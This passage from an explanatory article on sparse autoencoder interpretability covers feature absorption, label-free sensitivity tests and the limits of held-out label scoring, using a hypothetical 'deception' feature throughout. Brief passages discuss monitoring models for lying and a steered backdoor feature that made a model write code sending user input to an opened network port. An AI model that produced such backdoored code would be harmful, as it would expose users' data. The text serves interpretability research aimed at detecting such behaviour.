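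In TopK SAEs, a feature can also respond clearly to a token and still be set to zero. Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens where a more specific feature fired and the letter's feature didn't. With 20 active features per token, the letter's feature had a positive value before the TopK rule on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2% to 12% for a random feature. But it usually wasn't close to being kept. With 80 or more active features per token, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900.

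### Could the name be a likely victim?

None of these studies tested whether absorption makes features miss the names of their own concepts. The argument that it should is an inference.

In the proof, absorption reduces the penalty by a fixed amount each time the specific direction appears, so the total reduction grows with that direction's frequency. A frequent word is also a good candidate for its own feature, because the SAE can then reconstruct many vectors with a lower penalty. The name of a concept is often one of the most common words in text about it. If "deception" gets its own feature, and the model's general deception direction is also present whenever it reads the word, the SAE can reduce the penalty by adding the general direction to the word's feature. The general feature would then stay at zero on the word "deception" but still fire on the example of the car dealer and the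 odometer.

Findings about absorbing features fit this fairly well. Chanin and colleagues found that many respond to roughly one word in its various forms. Zhang and colleagues also found mostly words and word stems, often with their translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Chanin and colleagues also cite Bussmann and others, who broke a feature for "Einstein" into parts including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A feature for one name can evidently carry several general concepts, and each of those concepts might have a general feature that stays at zero on "Einstein".

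The weak point is the assumption that the general direction is present on the concept's name. A word that starts with S always has the property that a "starts with S" feature tracks, but a sentence can contain the word "deception" without anyone deceiving anyone. If the model represents the word separately from the act, the general direction is not present on the name for another feature to absorb.

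The coffee case from Llama 3.1 is easy to mistake for absorption, but it is better explained by a drinks feature that needs a drinking context. This feature, for wine and coffee, is at zero on "coffee" alone, and the same layer has another feature that fires on coffee in any context, as we would expect under absorption. But if the coffee feature had absorbed the drinks direction, the drinks feature should also tend to be at zero on "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". It presumably fires there, since its label mentions coffee and it responds to words after "cup of".

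### Measuring sensitivity without a label

It is easy to check whether a word starts with a given letter, but few people want to monitor a model for that. Most concepts have no list of correct answers to test a feature against, and the obvious substitute is the feature's label. An early attempt to use labels this way appeared in the July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of short notes that the company asks readers to treat like preliminary results at a lab meeting. According to Tian and colleagues, the method uses a feature's label to filter an existing dataset for relevant passages, then checks whether the feature fires on them. Chanin and colleagues cite it as finding that features were less sensitive than one would naively expect, for reasons that were still poorly understood.

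Filtering can make a feature's sensitivity look too low when the concept is rare. In the invented corpus of a million windows, 1,000 contain deception and the feature fires on 190 of them, a sensitivity of 19%. A filter that finds all 1,000 but also lets through 1% of the other windows would return 10,990 windows, of which 9,990 have nothing to do with deception. The feature would then appear to have a sensitivity of less than 2%.

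A wrong label causes a similar problem. If the label is broader than the feature, the filter returns passages outside the feature's concept, and a low score could result from either the label or the feature. Tian and colleagues designed their test to remove this ambiguity by having a language model write new texts directly from a feature's activating examples. They describe this as measuring sensitivity as though one had a perfect label, specific enough to produce only matching texts. When they added automatic labels to the prompt, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature. They attributed this to labels that were too general.

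Their main test used a public SAE with about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they collected ten of the strongest examples from 2 million tokens of text, plus five others sampled with a bias toward stronger activations. GPT-4.1 mini wrote all ten new texts in a single query, because separate queries produced more repetitive ones. Any activation above zero counted as firing.

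Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features, of which 2,061 met the conditions for testing. Of the 1,347 with high label scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of their new texts. Across all the tested features, sensitivity ranged from zero to one, and its correlation with the label score was only 0.24. Some features had high sensitivity but a poor label score. Tian and colleagues attributed most of these low scores to noise in the label test, because the features looked easy to interpret when they read the examples.

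A low score could still result from the language model writing poor texts. As a check, human annotators read a feature's real examples alongside one further text and judged how well it fitted them, without knowing which of three kinds of text it was.

| Kind of text | Number | What the annotators said |
|---|---|---|
| New text on which the feature had not fired | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples, one text "unrelated" |
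| Another real example of the feature | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Text written for a different feature | 16 | all "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

All the features in this check had high label scores, so it was a fair test of the most surprising cases. The annotators could hardly tell the failed texts from real examples. The texts weren't copies either, since a new text and a real example shared a run of five or more tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for two real examples.

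The check is small, and at least one of the annotators was a co-author of the paper. A more basic problem is that people and language models can overlook the same thing. If a feature responds only to a particular sentence position, or to a word that the model splits into tokens in a certain way, new texts could break that condition without anyone noticing. The feature would then get a low score for missing cases, even though it fires whenever its condition is met. The test does protect against this when the condition is easier to spot, since a writer who sees "Hello Tom" in all 15 examples will probably write "Hello" again.

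Tian and colleagues then compared SAEs of different widths. Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million, where a typical feature missed about one matching text in seven. The decline remained after they controlled for how often features fire. It also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven designs, on two language models.

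Absorption should cause a decline like this, since a wider SAE has more specific features that can take over from general ones. But sensitivity also declined in Matryoshka SAEs, where Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption, measured on a first-letter task, barely grew with width. Unless that task is a poor guide to absorption elsewhere, something else must also be lowering sensitivity.

### What the filters left out

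To be tested, a feature needed at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, and it had to fire on at least 90% of its own shortened examples. The second condition was meant to exclude features that need a lot of preceding text. Such features would fail on short new texts for that reason alone, so their scores would not measure missed cases.

However, the conditions exclude about four in five of the sampled features, and the excluded ones are not a random selection. A feature for people deceiving each other could easily fail both conditions, because deception is uncommon in ordinary web text and it often takes more than a sentence to establish that a speaker knows the truth and is hiding it. The share of 82 in 1,347 therefore applies to features that are fairly common and respond to local text. It could be much higher or lower for abstract concepts.

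The filtering also makes SAEs of different widths harder to compare, because it removed more features from the wider ones. The features left in the widest SAEs were probably simpler than average. If simple features are also more sensitive, the real decline in sensitivity is steeper than the measured one, but Tian and colleagues could not score the features they had excluded.

### When absorption is not the explanation

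The first-letter task can show how many of a feature's misses are due to absorption. Zhang and colleagues, who treat a concept as the set of examples it applies to, described each letter by the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of its words. Absorption accounted for only 19% of the words these features missed.

That figure should not be applied to every SAE, because it pools all 36 SAEs, including many with hardly any absorption. It also excludes features that fire on fewer than 70% of the words, which are the ones absorption would have affected most. In TopK SAEs with 16,000 or 65,000 features and at most 80 active per token, Zhang and colleagues found that absorption accounted for 50% to 71% of misses. For a sparse, wide SAE, absorption is still a good first guess for why a feature misses a word.

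Absorption is not always as clean as in the derivation, because the feature that takes over may represent something that only overlaps with the general concept. In one TopK SAE with about 4,000 features, the S feature missed 682 test words, 486 of them through absorption. A single feature was responsible for 306 of these cases. It responded to the letters "st", as in "stasis", but only 56% of the tokens it fired on started with S. Others had "st" later in the token, such as "RestController". Across all the SAEs, about half of the tokens that absorbing features fired on did not start with the letter in question.

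Zhang and colleagues also argue against the usual picture of a narrower concept inside a general one. None of the 7,067 absorbing features they found fired mainly where the letter's feature also fired. But this is weak evidence, because absorption means that the letter's feature does not fire when the absorbing feature does. Features 1085 and 6510 would fail the same test, even though "short" is a narrower concept than "starts with S".

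The remaining misses have at least two sources. Some SAEs lack a good feature for the letter. In ReLU SAEs with fewer than about 50 active features per token, the best features for a letter fired on only 9% to 70% of its words, and no other feature covered the rest. Across SAEs, the plain miss rate barely correlated with the absorption rate (0.15). The correlation rose to 0.95 when Zhang and colleagues counted only misses where another feature associated with the letter fired. So when a feature doesn't fire on a concept's name, a researcher can't call the miss absorption before finding the feature that fires there instead.

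The other source of misses is the language model itself. The features for B and M often missed Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-" and "me-". Absorption explained 1 of the 84 B misses and 6 of the 243 M misses that the probe still classified correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the first letter of these words only weakly. The same seems to hold more widely. For the most common type of letter feature, the probe was right on a median of 97% of the letter's words when the feature fired, but a median of only 36% when it didn't.

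The SAE had little to recover on those words, because the model's activations barely show the concept even though it is present in the spelling. Something similar could happen with "The seminar was about deception". If the model's activations don't represent any deception in that sentence, a deception feature that stays at zero hasn't missed a case.

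## The third view: the name is a poor test of the concept

The third view is that the feature and its label may both be fine, and that the mistake was to treat the concept's name as an example of the concept.

A valid concept feature could fail to fire on its concept's name for at least four reasons, some of which have much better evidence than others.

### Mentions and instances

The difference between a mention and an instance matters only for some concepts. A text can't contain the Golden Gate Bridge. It can only name or describe it, and using the name is the most obvious way to do that. If the bridge feature didn't fire on "the Golden Gate Bridge", this argument couldn't justify calling it a concept feature. The same goes for coffee. But people deceive each other with words, so a text can contain a deception without naming it. It can also contain sarcasm, flattery or errors in code without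 naming them.

A test on the word "addition" would not reveal what Templeton and colleagues found about an addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature fires on the function name "bar" when the code defines "bar" to add two numbers, but not when the code defines it to multiply them. It also fires if "bar" only calls another function that adds. When the researchers forced the feature to a high activation while the model read a function that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

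For deception, we also need to distinguish describing a lie from telling one. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A deception feature could respond to the word, to stories about deceit (such as one about a dealer winding back an odometer), to lies the model itself is writing to a user, or to some combination of these. Its top examples usually come from a corpus written by people rather than by the model, so they can't show whether the feature fires when the model lies, which is what someone monitoring the model needs to know.

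The main evidence against this argument also comes from Templeton and colleagues. They report that their features respond both to concrete instances of a concept and to abstract discussion of it, such as code with a security vulnerability and text about security vulnerabilities. Their backdoor feature fires on discussions of backdoors, and also on images of hidden cameras and of jewelry with a USB drive inside. When they raised its activation, the model wrote code that opened a network port and sent user input to it, with a variable called "socket_backdoor". If most features respond to both instances and discussion, a deception feature should fire on text about deception too, and it is suspicious if it doesn't.

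This point has two limitations. First, Templeton and colleagues mostly found features by giving the model a prompt about a concept and checking which features fired most strongly. This method favours features that respond to mentions. Second, a discussion of backdoors usually explains what a backdoor does, so it contains far more information about the concept than a sentence that only names a seminar's topic.

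The researchers also listed the five features that fired most strongly on "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". One was the feature for the bridge itself. The others responded to:

- the word "bridge" in several languages
- words in phrases involving "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- the names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu

The model evidently has separate features for a word and for the thing it names. Both fire on the same token for the bridge, but the seminar sentence might activate only the feature for the word "deception". A researcher who found the feature for deception itself at zero would then be looking at the wrong feature. This guess is reasonable, but it is a poor default assumption because some features respond to both discussion and instances of a concept.

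### Words without a context

An SAE is trained on running text, in which nearly every token has many others before it. If a tester types only the word "deception", the SAE receives a kind of activation vector that was rare in its training. In an appendix to *The Grounding Gap*, a study of how language models represent abstract concepts, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) note that many SAE features do not fire on isolated tokens. They give this as their reason for testing features on whole sentences. The remark is useful practical advice, but it comes without figures, and we can't tell from it how often this happens or to which features.

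The encoder formula shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, the bias was −2 and the product $w_i \cdot x$ was 1.7 on the word "deception" alone, which was most of what the feature needed to fire but not enough. Suppose the same word comes at the end of a story about a con man, and the model's processing of the story raises the product to 2.5. The feature now fires, with an activation of 0.5.

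A technical error can produce a similar result. Developers train many language models with a special marker, the beginning-of-sequence token, at the start of every text. In many of these models, the first position has an abnormal activation vector, often far longer than the others, almost regardless of which token is there. Normally the marker occupies this position and the first word has a fairly ordinary vector. If the tester's software leaves the marker out, the first piece of "deception" takes the first position and gets the abnormal vector.

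The SAE's output on that token then reflects the position more than the word. Researchers often exclude the first position when they train an SAE, so the SAE may never have learned to reconstruct such a vector. The deception feature might stay at zero while unrelated features fire strongly. Adding the marker removes this problem, though the word still has no context.

None of this explains why a feature would fail to fire on "The seminar was about deception", where four ordinary words come before the name. It also can't fully explain why the feature for wine and coffee in Llama 3.1 doesn't fire on "coffee" alone. Another feature in the same layer fires on coffee whatever the surrounding words, so the bare word is evidently enough for some features.

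### Features that fire before the name

A language model uses the activation vector at each token to predict the next token. Some features, called output features, therefore help determine which word comes next. An output feature for a concept is active on the token before the concept's name. At the name itself, the model is predicting the token after it, so the feature can be zero.

Chlapanis and colleagues designed their experiment around this. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Google's language models, to write ten sentences for each of 426 nouns, each ending in the noun and making it easy to guess. They then removed the noun, gave the rest of the sentence to Google's smaller Gemma 3 models and recorded the SAE features on the last remaining token. One sentence for "surprise" described people who seem to have forgotten your birthday and then jump out of the dark, and with the noun removed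 it ended in "they have planned a". A feature that helps the model produce "surprise" should fire on that final "a".

In the 4-billion-parameter model, few features responded consistently to an upcoming noun before about layer 15. Around 1,500 did at layer 17, and about 3,500 did at layer 24. If these features are mostly output features, testing whether features fire on the concept's name should miss more of them in later layers.

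The researchers kept the features that responded to at least five nouns of one kind, such as social or sensory nouns. They then gave the model prompts asking for a word's properties, and recorded each feature's activation at the end of the prompt, where the answer would begin. For most of the dimensions on which people had rated the words, the best-matching feature correlated with the ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. These correlations are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the best match from many candidates. But steering the selected features also increased the number of matching properties in the model's answers by between 1.7% and 14.7%. Someone who tested the features only on the word's own token could have missed these results.

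However, a feature that fires just before a noun may not be an output feature. It may respond to the scene the earlier words describe, such as a birthday party. Chlapanis and colleagues suspect that the features they kept for whole categories mostly reflect the theme of the sentence.

#### "X" and "say X"

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried to make this distinction when writing labels. An attribution graph shows which features influenced a particular prediction, and the researchers wanted a language model, GPT-5 mini, to label the features and sort them into groups. The features came from transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it reproduces the output of one part of a layer, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input.

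Their instructions separate a feature for a concept, "X", from a feature that signals that the concept is about to appear, "say X". For each feature, the labelling model received five activating examples and a list of the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. It then applied these rules:

- If the feature fires on content words, the label is the concept itself.
- If it fires on structural words, such as prepositions, articles or punctuation, the label may be "say X", but only if X consistently comes right after them.
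- If the case is unclear, the label should be plain "X", because "say X" is the stronger claim.

When the model later grouped the features, it was instructed not to put "California" and "say California" together. The two should behave very differently in a test on the name, because a "California" feature should fire on "California", while a "say California" feature should fire on a word like "in" when the rest of the sentence makes "California" likely to come next.

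An output feature can also fire where its word never appears. For the prompt "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", the model's top prediction was "Animated". The graph contained active groups of features for animation, documentaries and movies, and Patel and colleagues took this to mean that the model was promoting several continuations at once. A test for documentaries would therefore find active features in a text that doesn't mention documentaries. In another graph, features related to rivers were active when the prompt described a highway that "begins to follow the North". The model predicted "Fork", and further sampling gave "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers interpreted this as planning ahead, but highways often follow rivers, so the opening words alone might have activated those features.

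Patel and colleagues checked that their groups were interpretable. They also found that suppressing the groups for an intermediate step, such as Texas in a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, made the correct answer less likely, while amplifying them made it more likely. But these checks don't show whether the labelling model was right each time it chose between "X" and "say X", so the rules for that choice, though sensible, still need to be tested separately.

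Other features fire after the name. Templeton and colleagues describe a California feature that is more active on the text following "California" than on the word itself. They also studied a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which never names California. The feature was among the five with the most effect on the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany", although it ranked 97th by activation. A tester should therefore look at the tokens on both sides of a name as well as the name itself.

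An informal proposal would sort features before labelling by where their examples resemble each other. The examples of an input feature are alike at the firing token and just before it, and those of an output feature are alike just after it. A "cross" feature has a pattern that is visible only when both sides are read together, and an "obscure" feature has no visible pattern. Software would compare the passages to measure the resemblance, so that researchers could reserve expensive labelling for the harder features.

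The idea is useful here because it indicates which tokens to check, but the evidence for it is very weak. It came from an experiment on 40 features of Gemma 3 27B in which labels from three methods all scored close to chance. Failure to sort the features first is only one of many possible causes of that result, and the experiment did not test the four categories.

One objection is that output features do not excuse a wrong prediction. If a feature makes the model more likely to write "deception", the label "deception" is misleading and "say deception" is better. The feature is sound and the test was unfair, but the label still needs correcting.

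### Categories without a human name

The reasons so far have each assumed that some human word fits the feature. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption in their work on the geometry of SAEs. They contrast the Platonic view that a concept is an abstract entity existing apart from its instances with the view that a concept is the set of things it applies to. They adopt the second view because researchers already interpret features through sets of examples.

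A human concept is then a set of inputs $C$, and the feature has a set of its own, containing every input on which it fires:

$$N_i = \{x : a_i(x) > 0\}$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$. How well the feature has learned the concept depends on how well the two sets match. Zhang and colleagues measure the mismatch as the share of inputs that belong to only one of the sets. In the invented corpus from earlier, the deception feature missed 810 of the 1,000 deceptive windows and fired on 10 others, so the mismatch is 820 in a million, or 0.082%. This low figure is weak evidence of a match, because a feature that never fired would score only 0.1%. For rare concepts, the F1 score that Zhang and colleagues use in their experiments is far more informative, and the invented feature's F1 score is only 0.32 out of 1.

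This definition gives the name no special status. If $C$ contains the texts in which somebody deceives somebody, it excludes the seminar sentence, and an activation of zero is correct. If $C$ contains the texts about deception, it includes the sentence, and the feature has missed a case. The label "deception" could refer to either set, so people can agree on every activation and still disagree about whether the feature failed.

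On this definition, the set of things a feature responds to is also a concept. A feature that seems to respond to several unrelated things is therefore incoherent only by the standards of human vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues cite Hewitt and others, who argue that machines have concepts that human words can't name.

They also prove when a single feature can match a concept exactly. A ReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activation vectors. If $X$ is the set of all the inputs under study, one feature can separate $C$ from the rest only if

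$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(X \setminus C)} = \varnothing$$

$\mathrm{Conv}(C)$ contains the vectors in $C$ and everything that lies between them, and the bar adds the edge of the other region. The condition is that the two regions must not touch. An English word may not pick out a set of texts that meets this condition. If it doesn't, even the best single feature will have a boundary that matches no word's. The proof concerns which features could exist, so it can't show how often training produces features without a name.

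*VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared feature directions with token embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to the items in its vocabulary before the first layer. For ordinary SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, most features had a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the nearest token. That doesn't mean the features lacked names, because a feature for a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, needn't lie near any single token.

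The researchers then trained SAEs with an extra reward for keeping each feature close to some token. About 90% of the features in layers 0 to 10 had a similarity of at least 0.8 to a token, and reconstruction was as good as before. Good reconstruction therefore does not require features to be as far from individual words as they are in ordinary SAEs. However, reconstruction was very poor when the researchers forced every feature to equal a token embedding exactly. They also caution that the nearest token does not explain a feature, whose meaning still has to come from its behaviour.

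#### Judging a feature without a label

If some features have no name, a test that starts from a label will underrate them. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, propose instead to call a feature interpretable if a person can tell the texts it fires on from those it doesn't, without having to describe the difference.

In their main test, a player has to pick out the intruder among five passages of 32 tokens each. The feature fires on four of them, and the tokens it fires on are marked. The intruder comes from texts on which other features fire but this one doesn't, and a similar number of its tokens are marked at random. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

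The two researchers played the game themselves on 105 features from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They picked the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the four passages came from the top of the feature's activation range. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs, so a language model can largely replace the human player. They also tried a version that needs less compute, using a small model to measure whether a feature's passages resemble each other more than they resemble other text. After extra training for this task, the small model's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human results.

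The human scores correlated less well with two standard tests of labels, at 0.48 and 0.77. Whether a feature's label scores well is evidently a different question from whether people can see what the feature responds to.

In another version of the game, Paulo and Belrose used five passages on which the feature fired, but with a different strength on one of them. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among four strong ones 51% of the time. It found a strong example among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. Strong examples apparently share something that weak ones lack. Defining a concept as a set hides this difference, because all activations above zero are treated the same.

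The intruder results support the claim that a feature can be understandable without a written label, but they don't show that any of these features lacks a human name. A player who sees four passages with weights and durations will probably think of the label "units of measurement" before picking the fifth. The intruder is also an unrelated text, so players may be able to spot it from the topic alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns even in the top examples of random directions in BERT, so a high score on strong examples may be weaker evidence than it seems.

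For a feature that doesn't fire on its name, the larger problem is that players never see a text that the feature should have fired on but didn't. It would help to use the seminar sentence as the fifth passage, alongside four other short sentences on which the feature does fire. If players who haven't seen the label keep choosing the seminar sentence, the feature's failure to fire on it fits a pattern that people can recognise. If they can't tell it from the others, the feature has probably missed a case.

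### What an excuse has to predict

Together, these reasons can excuse almost any failure to fire. If a feature doesn't fire on a word alone, someone defending its label can say the word had no context. If it doesn't fire on the word in a sentence, they can say that the sentence only mentioned the word, that the feature fires one token earlier, or that the model's category differs slightly from the human one. A label that can be defended against every failure no longer predicts anything. An excuse is worth considering only if the person making it also predicts where the feature will fire.

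| Proposed reason for the zero | Where the feature should fire | What would count against the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The text only mentions deception | Stories of deceit that never use the word | Zeros on those stories |
| The word had no context | The same word in ordinary sentences, with the start marker in place | Zeros in those sentences as well |
| It is an output feature | Tokens just before the word, in texts that make the word likely | Zeros there, or no effect on the model's next word |
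| The category has no human name | New texts that people pick out using only the feature's examples | People do no better than chance |

Nothing in "The seminar was about" makes "deception" a likely next word, so a "say deception" feature could stay at zero throughout that sentence. A fair test would need texts like the riddles Chlapanis and colleagues used.

How strongly a zero on the seminar sentence counts against the deception label depends on how often a true deception feature would fire on that sentence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unrelated feature stays at zero on 99% of texts. If a true deception feature would fire on the seminar sentence 90% of the time, and so stay at zero 10% of the time, a zero is about ten times as likely for the unrelated feature. That is strong evidence against the label. Now suppose that a true deception feature responds to instances of deception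 and fires on only 30% of mere mentions. It then stays at zero on 70% of mentions, compared with 99% for the unrelated feature, so a zero on the seminar sentence is very weak evidence against the label.

But anyone who makes this second assumption must also expect the feature to fire on instances of the concept. If it should fire on 90% of them, a zero on the story of the car dealer counts against the label by the full factor of ten, and two independent zeros of this kind count against it by a factor of about a hundred. The excuse for the seminar sentence doesn't apply to those stories, because they contain what the feature is supposed to detect.

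Even when an excuse leads to a correct prediction, the original label usually has to change. "Deception" becomes "people deceiving each other" or "say deception", and "wine and coffee" becomes "whatever somebody is drinking". On the third view, the feature in these cases still counts as a concept feature, but its label was too short or misleading. The original label can be kept unchanged only when the test itself was faulty, for example because the software left out the start marker.

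## What a score on held-out text can and cannot detect

Researchers usually check a label by testing whether it predicts the feature's activations on *held-out text*, meaning text that wasn't used to write the label. They give the label to a *scorer*, a language model that can't see the activations, and compare its predictions with the actual activations. This catches many bad labels. But most methods choose test texts according to where the feature fires, which makes it very hard to notice texts about the concept on which the feature doesn't fire.

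### Simulation

*Simulation* is the oldest of these methods. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed it at OpenAI to score GPT-4's labels for single neurons in GPT-2. It works in three steps:

1. Software selects some passages and records the true activation on each token.
2. The scorer receives the label and the passages, without the activations, and predicts an activation for every token.
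3. Software computes the Pearson correlation between the two sets of numbers.

If $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$, $s_t$ is the predicted one, and a bar marks an average, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

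The choice of passages is a bigger problem than the formula. According to Paulo and colleagues, researchers normally combine the highest-activating passages with random ones from the corpus. This saves compute, because a scorer that has to predict every token needs a lot of it.

Bills and colleagues scored each label on ten passages, five with top activations and five random. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show that this sample can fail to detect that a label is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but it can still get a perfect score unless one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that the five include one is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%.

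EleutherAI makes the same criticism, using the label "the word stop" as an example. A scorer can predict a high activation on every "stop" and still get a high correlation, even though the feature fires on it only after words like "don't". The OpenAI team had seen this problem early. Leo Gao found a "don't stop" neuron during the project and was the first to notice that the labels were too broad.

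### Detection and fuzzing

An SAE feature is zero on nearly all text, so Paulo and colleagues argue that it matters more for a label to predict whether the feature fires than how strongly. Based on this idea, they introduced four tests that need less compute: detection, fuzzing, surprisal and embedding. Surprisal measures how much the label helps a language model predict the words of a passage, and embedding compares vectors that a small model computes for the label and the passage. Detection and fuzzing agreed much better with human ratings than surprisal and embedding did.

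In *detection*, the scorer reads the label and five shuffled passages, and marks each passage 1 if it fits the label and 0 if it doesn't. In one example from the prompt, the label is about American football positions, and the scorer should accept a passage about a tight end and reject one about the names of the months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages on which the feature fires, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 on which it doesn't.

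In *fuzzing*, the scorer reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether all the marked tokens fit the label. EleutherAI's original version used only passages on which the feature fires. Software marked the firing tokens in 50 passages and random non-firing tokens in 20, and the scorer had to tell the two kinds of passage apart.

The score for either test can be the *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the scorer's accuracy on positive examples and its accuracy on negative ones. Guessing gives 0.5. Some researchers instead report the AUC, the probability that the scorer ranks a positive example above a negative one. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with 100 passages each, using Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation.

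These tests work well for finding labels that leave out part of what a feature responds to. One feature fired on text about buffers, on "buff" and on the television series *Buffy*. A label written from its top-activating examples mentioned only buffers and scored 0.74 on detection and 0.80 on fuzzing. A label written from examples across the whole activation range scored 0.93 and 0.95. The test passages included weaker activations, and the narrower label lost points on them.

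Disagreements between the tests are also informative. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature vaguely labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the marked tokens were verbs like "is", but 0.43 on detection, because a great many passages contain such verbs. Another feature, labelled as web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily recognise a marked web address but couldn't predict which parts of it would activate the feature.

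### Purity

*Purity* measures whether a feature's strong activations are reserved for the concept in its label. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, a set of four tests for labels, have a language model rate passages from a natural corpus. It gives 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly expressed and 2 if it is clearly expressed. They discard the passages rated 1 and sort the rest by the feature's activation. The score is the average precision:

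$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

The sum runs over activation thresholds $j$, from highest to lowest. $p_j$ is the share of passages above the threshold that contain the concept, and $r_j$ is the share of all concept passages in the sample that are above it. If unrelated passages have high activations, $p_j$ is low at the highest thresholds, which lowers the score.

All of these tests are still in use. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compares simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, mainly to find out how stable the scores are when researchers change details of the procedure. A score could be perfectly stable and still not reflect the texts on which a feature fails to fire.

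### How 810 misses disappear

The hypothetical deception feature has a precision of 95%, but it does not fire on 810 of the 1,000 deceptive windows in its corpus of a million windows.

Suppose a researcher uses detection to test the label "deception" on 50 windows where the feature fires and 50 *silent* windows, where it doesn't. If the scorer recognises deception perfectly, it will accept 95% of the firing windows, because 95% of them contain deception. The result then depends entirely on where the silent windows come from.

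| Silent windows in the test | Right on firing windows | Right on silent windows | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 95% | 99.9% | 0.975 |
| Chosen because they contain deception | 95% | 0% | 0.475 |

The feature, the label and the scorer are the same in both rows. In the first row, the label scores very well because a random sample of 50 silent windows has only about a 4% chance of including any with deception. In the second row, the scorer wrongly predicts that the feature will fire on every silent window, so the label scores slightly worse than guessing.

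A larger random sample wouldn't help. If $\pi$ is the feature's precision and $m$ is the share of silent windows that contain the concept, the expected score for a perfect scorer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\pi + 1 - m)$$

Precision has a large effect on this score. Sensitivity affects it only through $m$, which can't be much higher than the share of all windows that contain deception, which is 0.001. Missed cases can therefore lower the score by about 0.0005 at most. A feature with the same precision that caught 95% of all deception would also score 0.975.

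This problem is less serious for common concepts. If 30% of windows contained the concept, a feature with the same precision and sensitivity would score about 0.85, because about a quarter of the randomly chosen windows where it doesn't fire would contain the concept. But SAEs are mostly useful for finding specific concepts, and few of those appear in 30% of windows.

The other formulas also give lower scores on the full corpus than on the sample. If we treat the feature and the perfect scorer as yes-or-no signals for each window, their Pearson correlation falls from about 0.95 on the sample of 50 firing and 50 random silent windows to 0.42 on the full corpus. Purity falls from about 0.95 to 0.18.

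Measuring a feature's sensitivity requires a sample of texts that contain the concept, chosen without regard to whether the feature fires on them. A test that takes its positive examples from texts on which the feature fires lacks such a sample, so it can't measure sensitivity whatever formula it uses.

Paulo and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of the corpus, so a random passage where a feature doesn't fire is unlikely to contain the word it responds to. Such a passage can't show whether the feature responds to that word everywhere or only in certain contexts. They and EleutherAI suggest taking these silent passages from the examples of other features with similar decoder directions.

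That could recover some of the missing cases, because under absorption a more specific feature fires on them. But the search might miss that feature. The feature that absorbed "starts with S" on the word "short" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for that letter.

#### Broad labels and the choice of measure

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a small example to show why looking only at text that makes a feature fire can't reveal that a label is too broad. A neuron sees six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". The table scores four labels. The last column gives intersection over union, which is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

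| Label | Precision | Sensitivity | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(Oikarinen and colleagues describe the label instead of the neuron, so they call the first column recall and the second precision.) Someone who looks only at the firing images can't tell "animal" from "pet", because they all show an animal.

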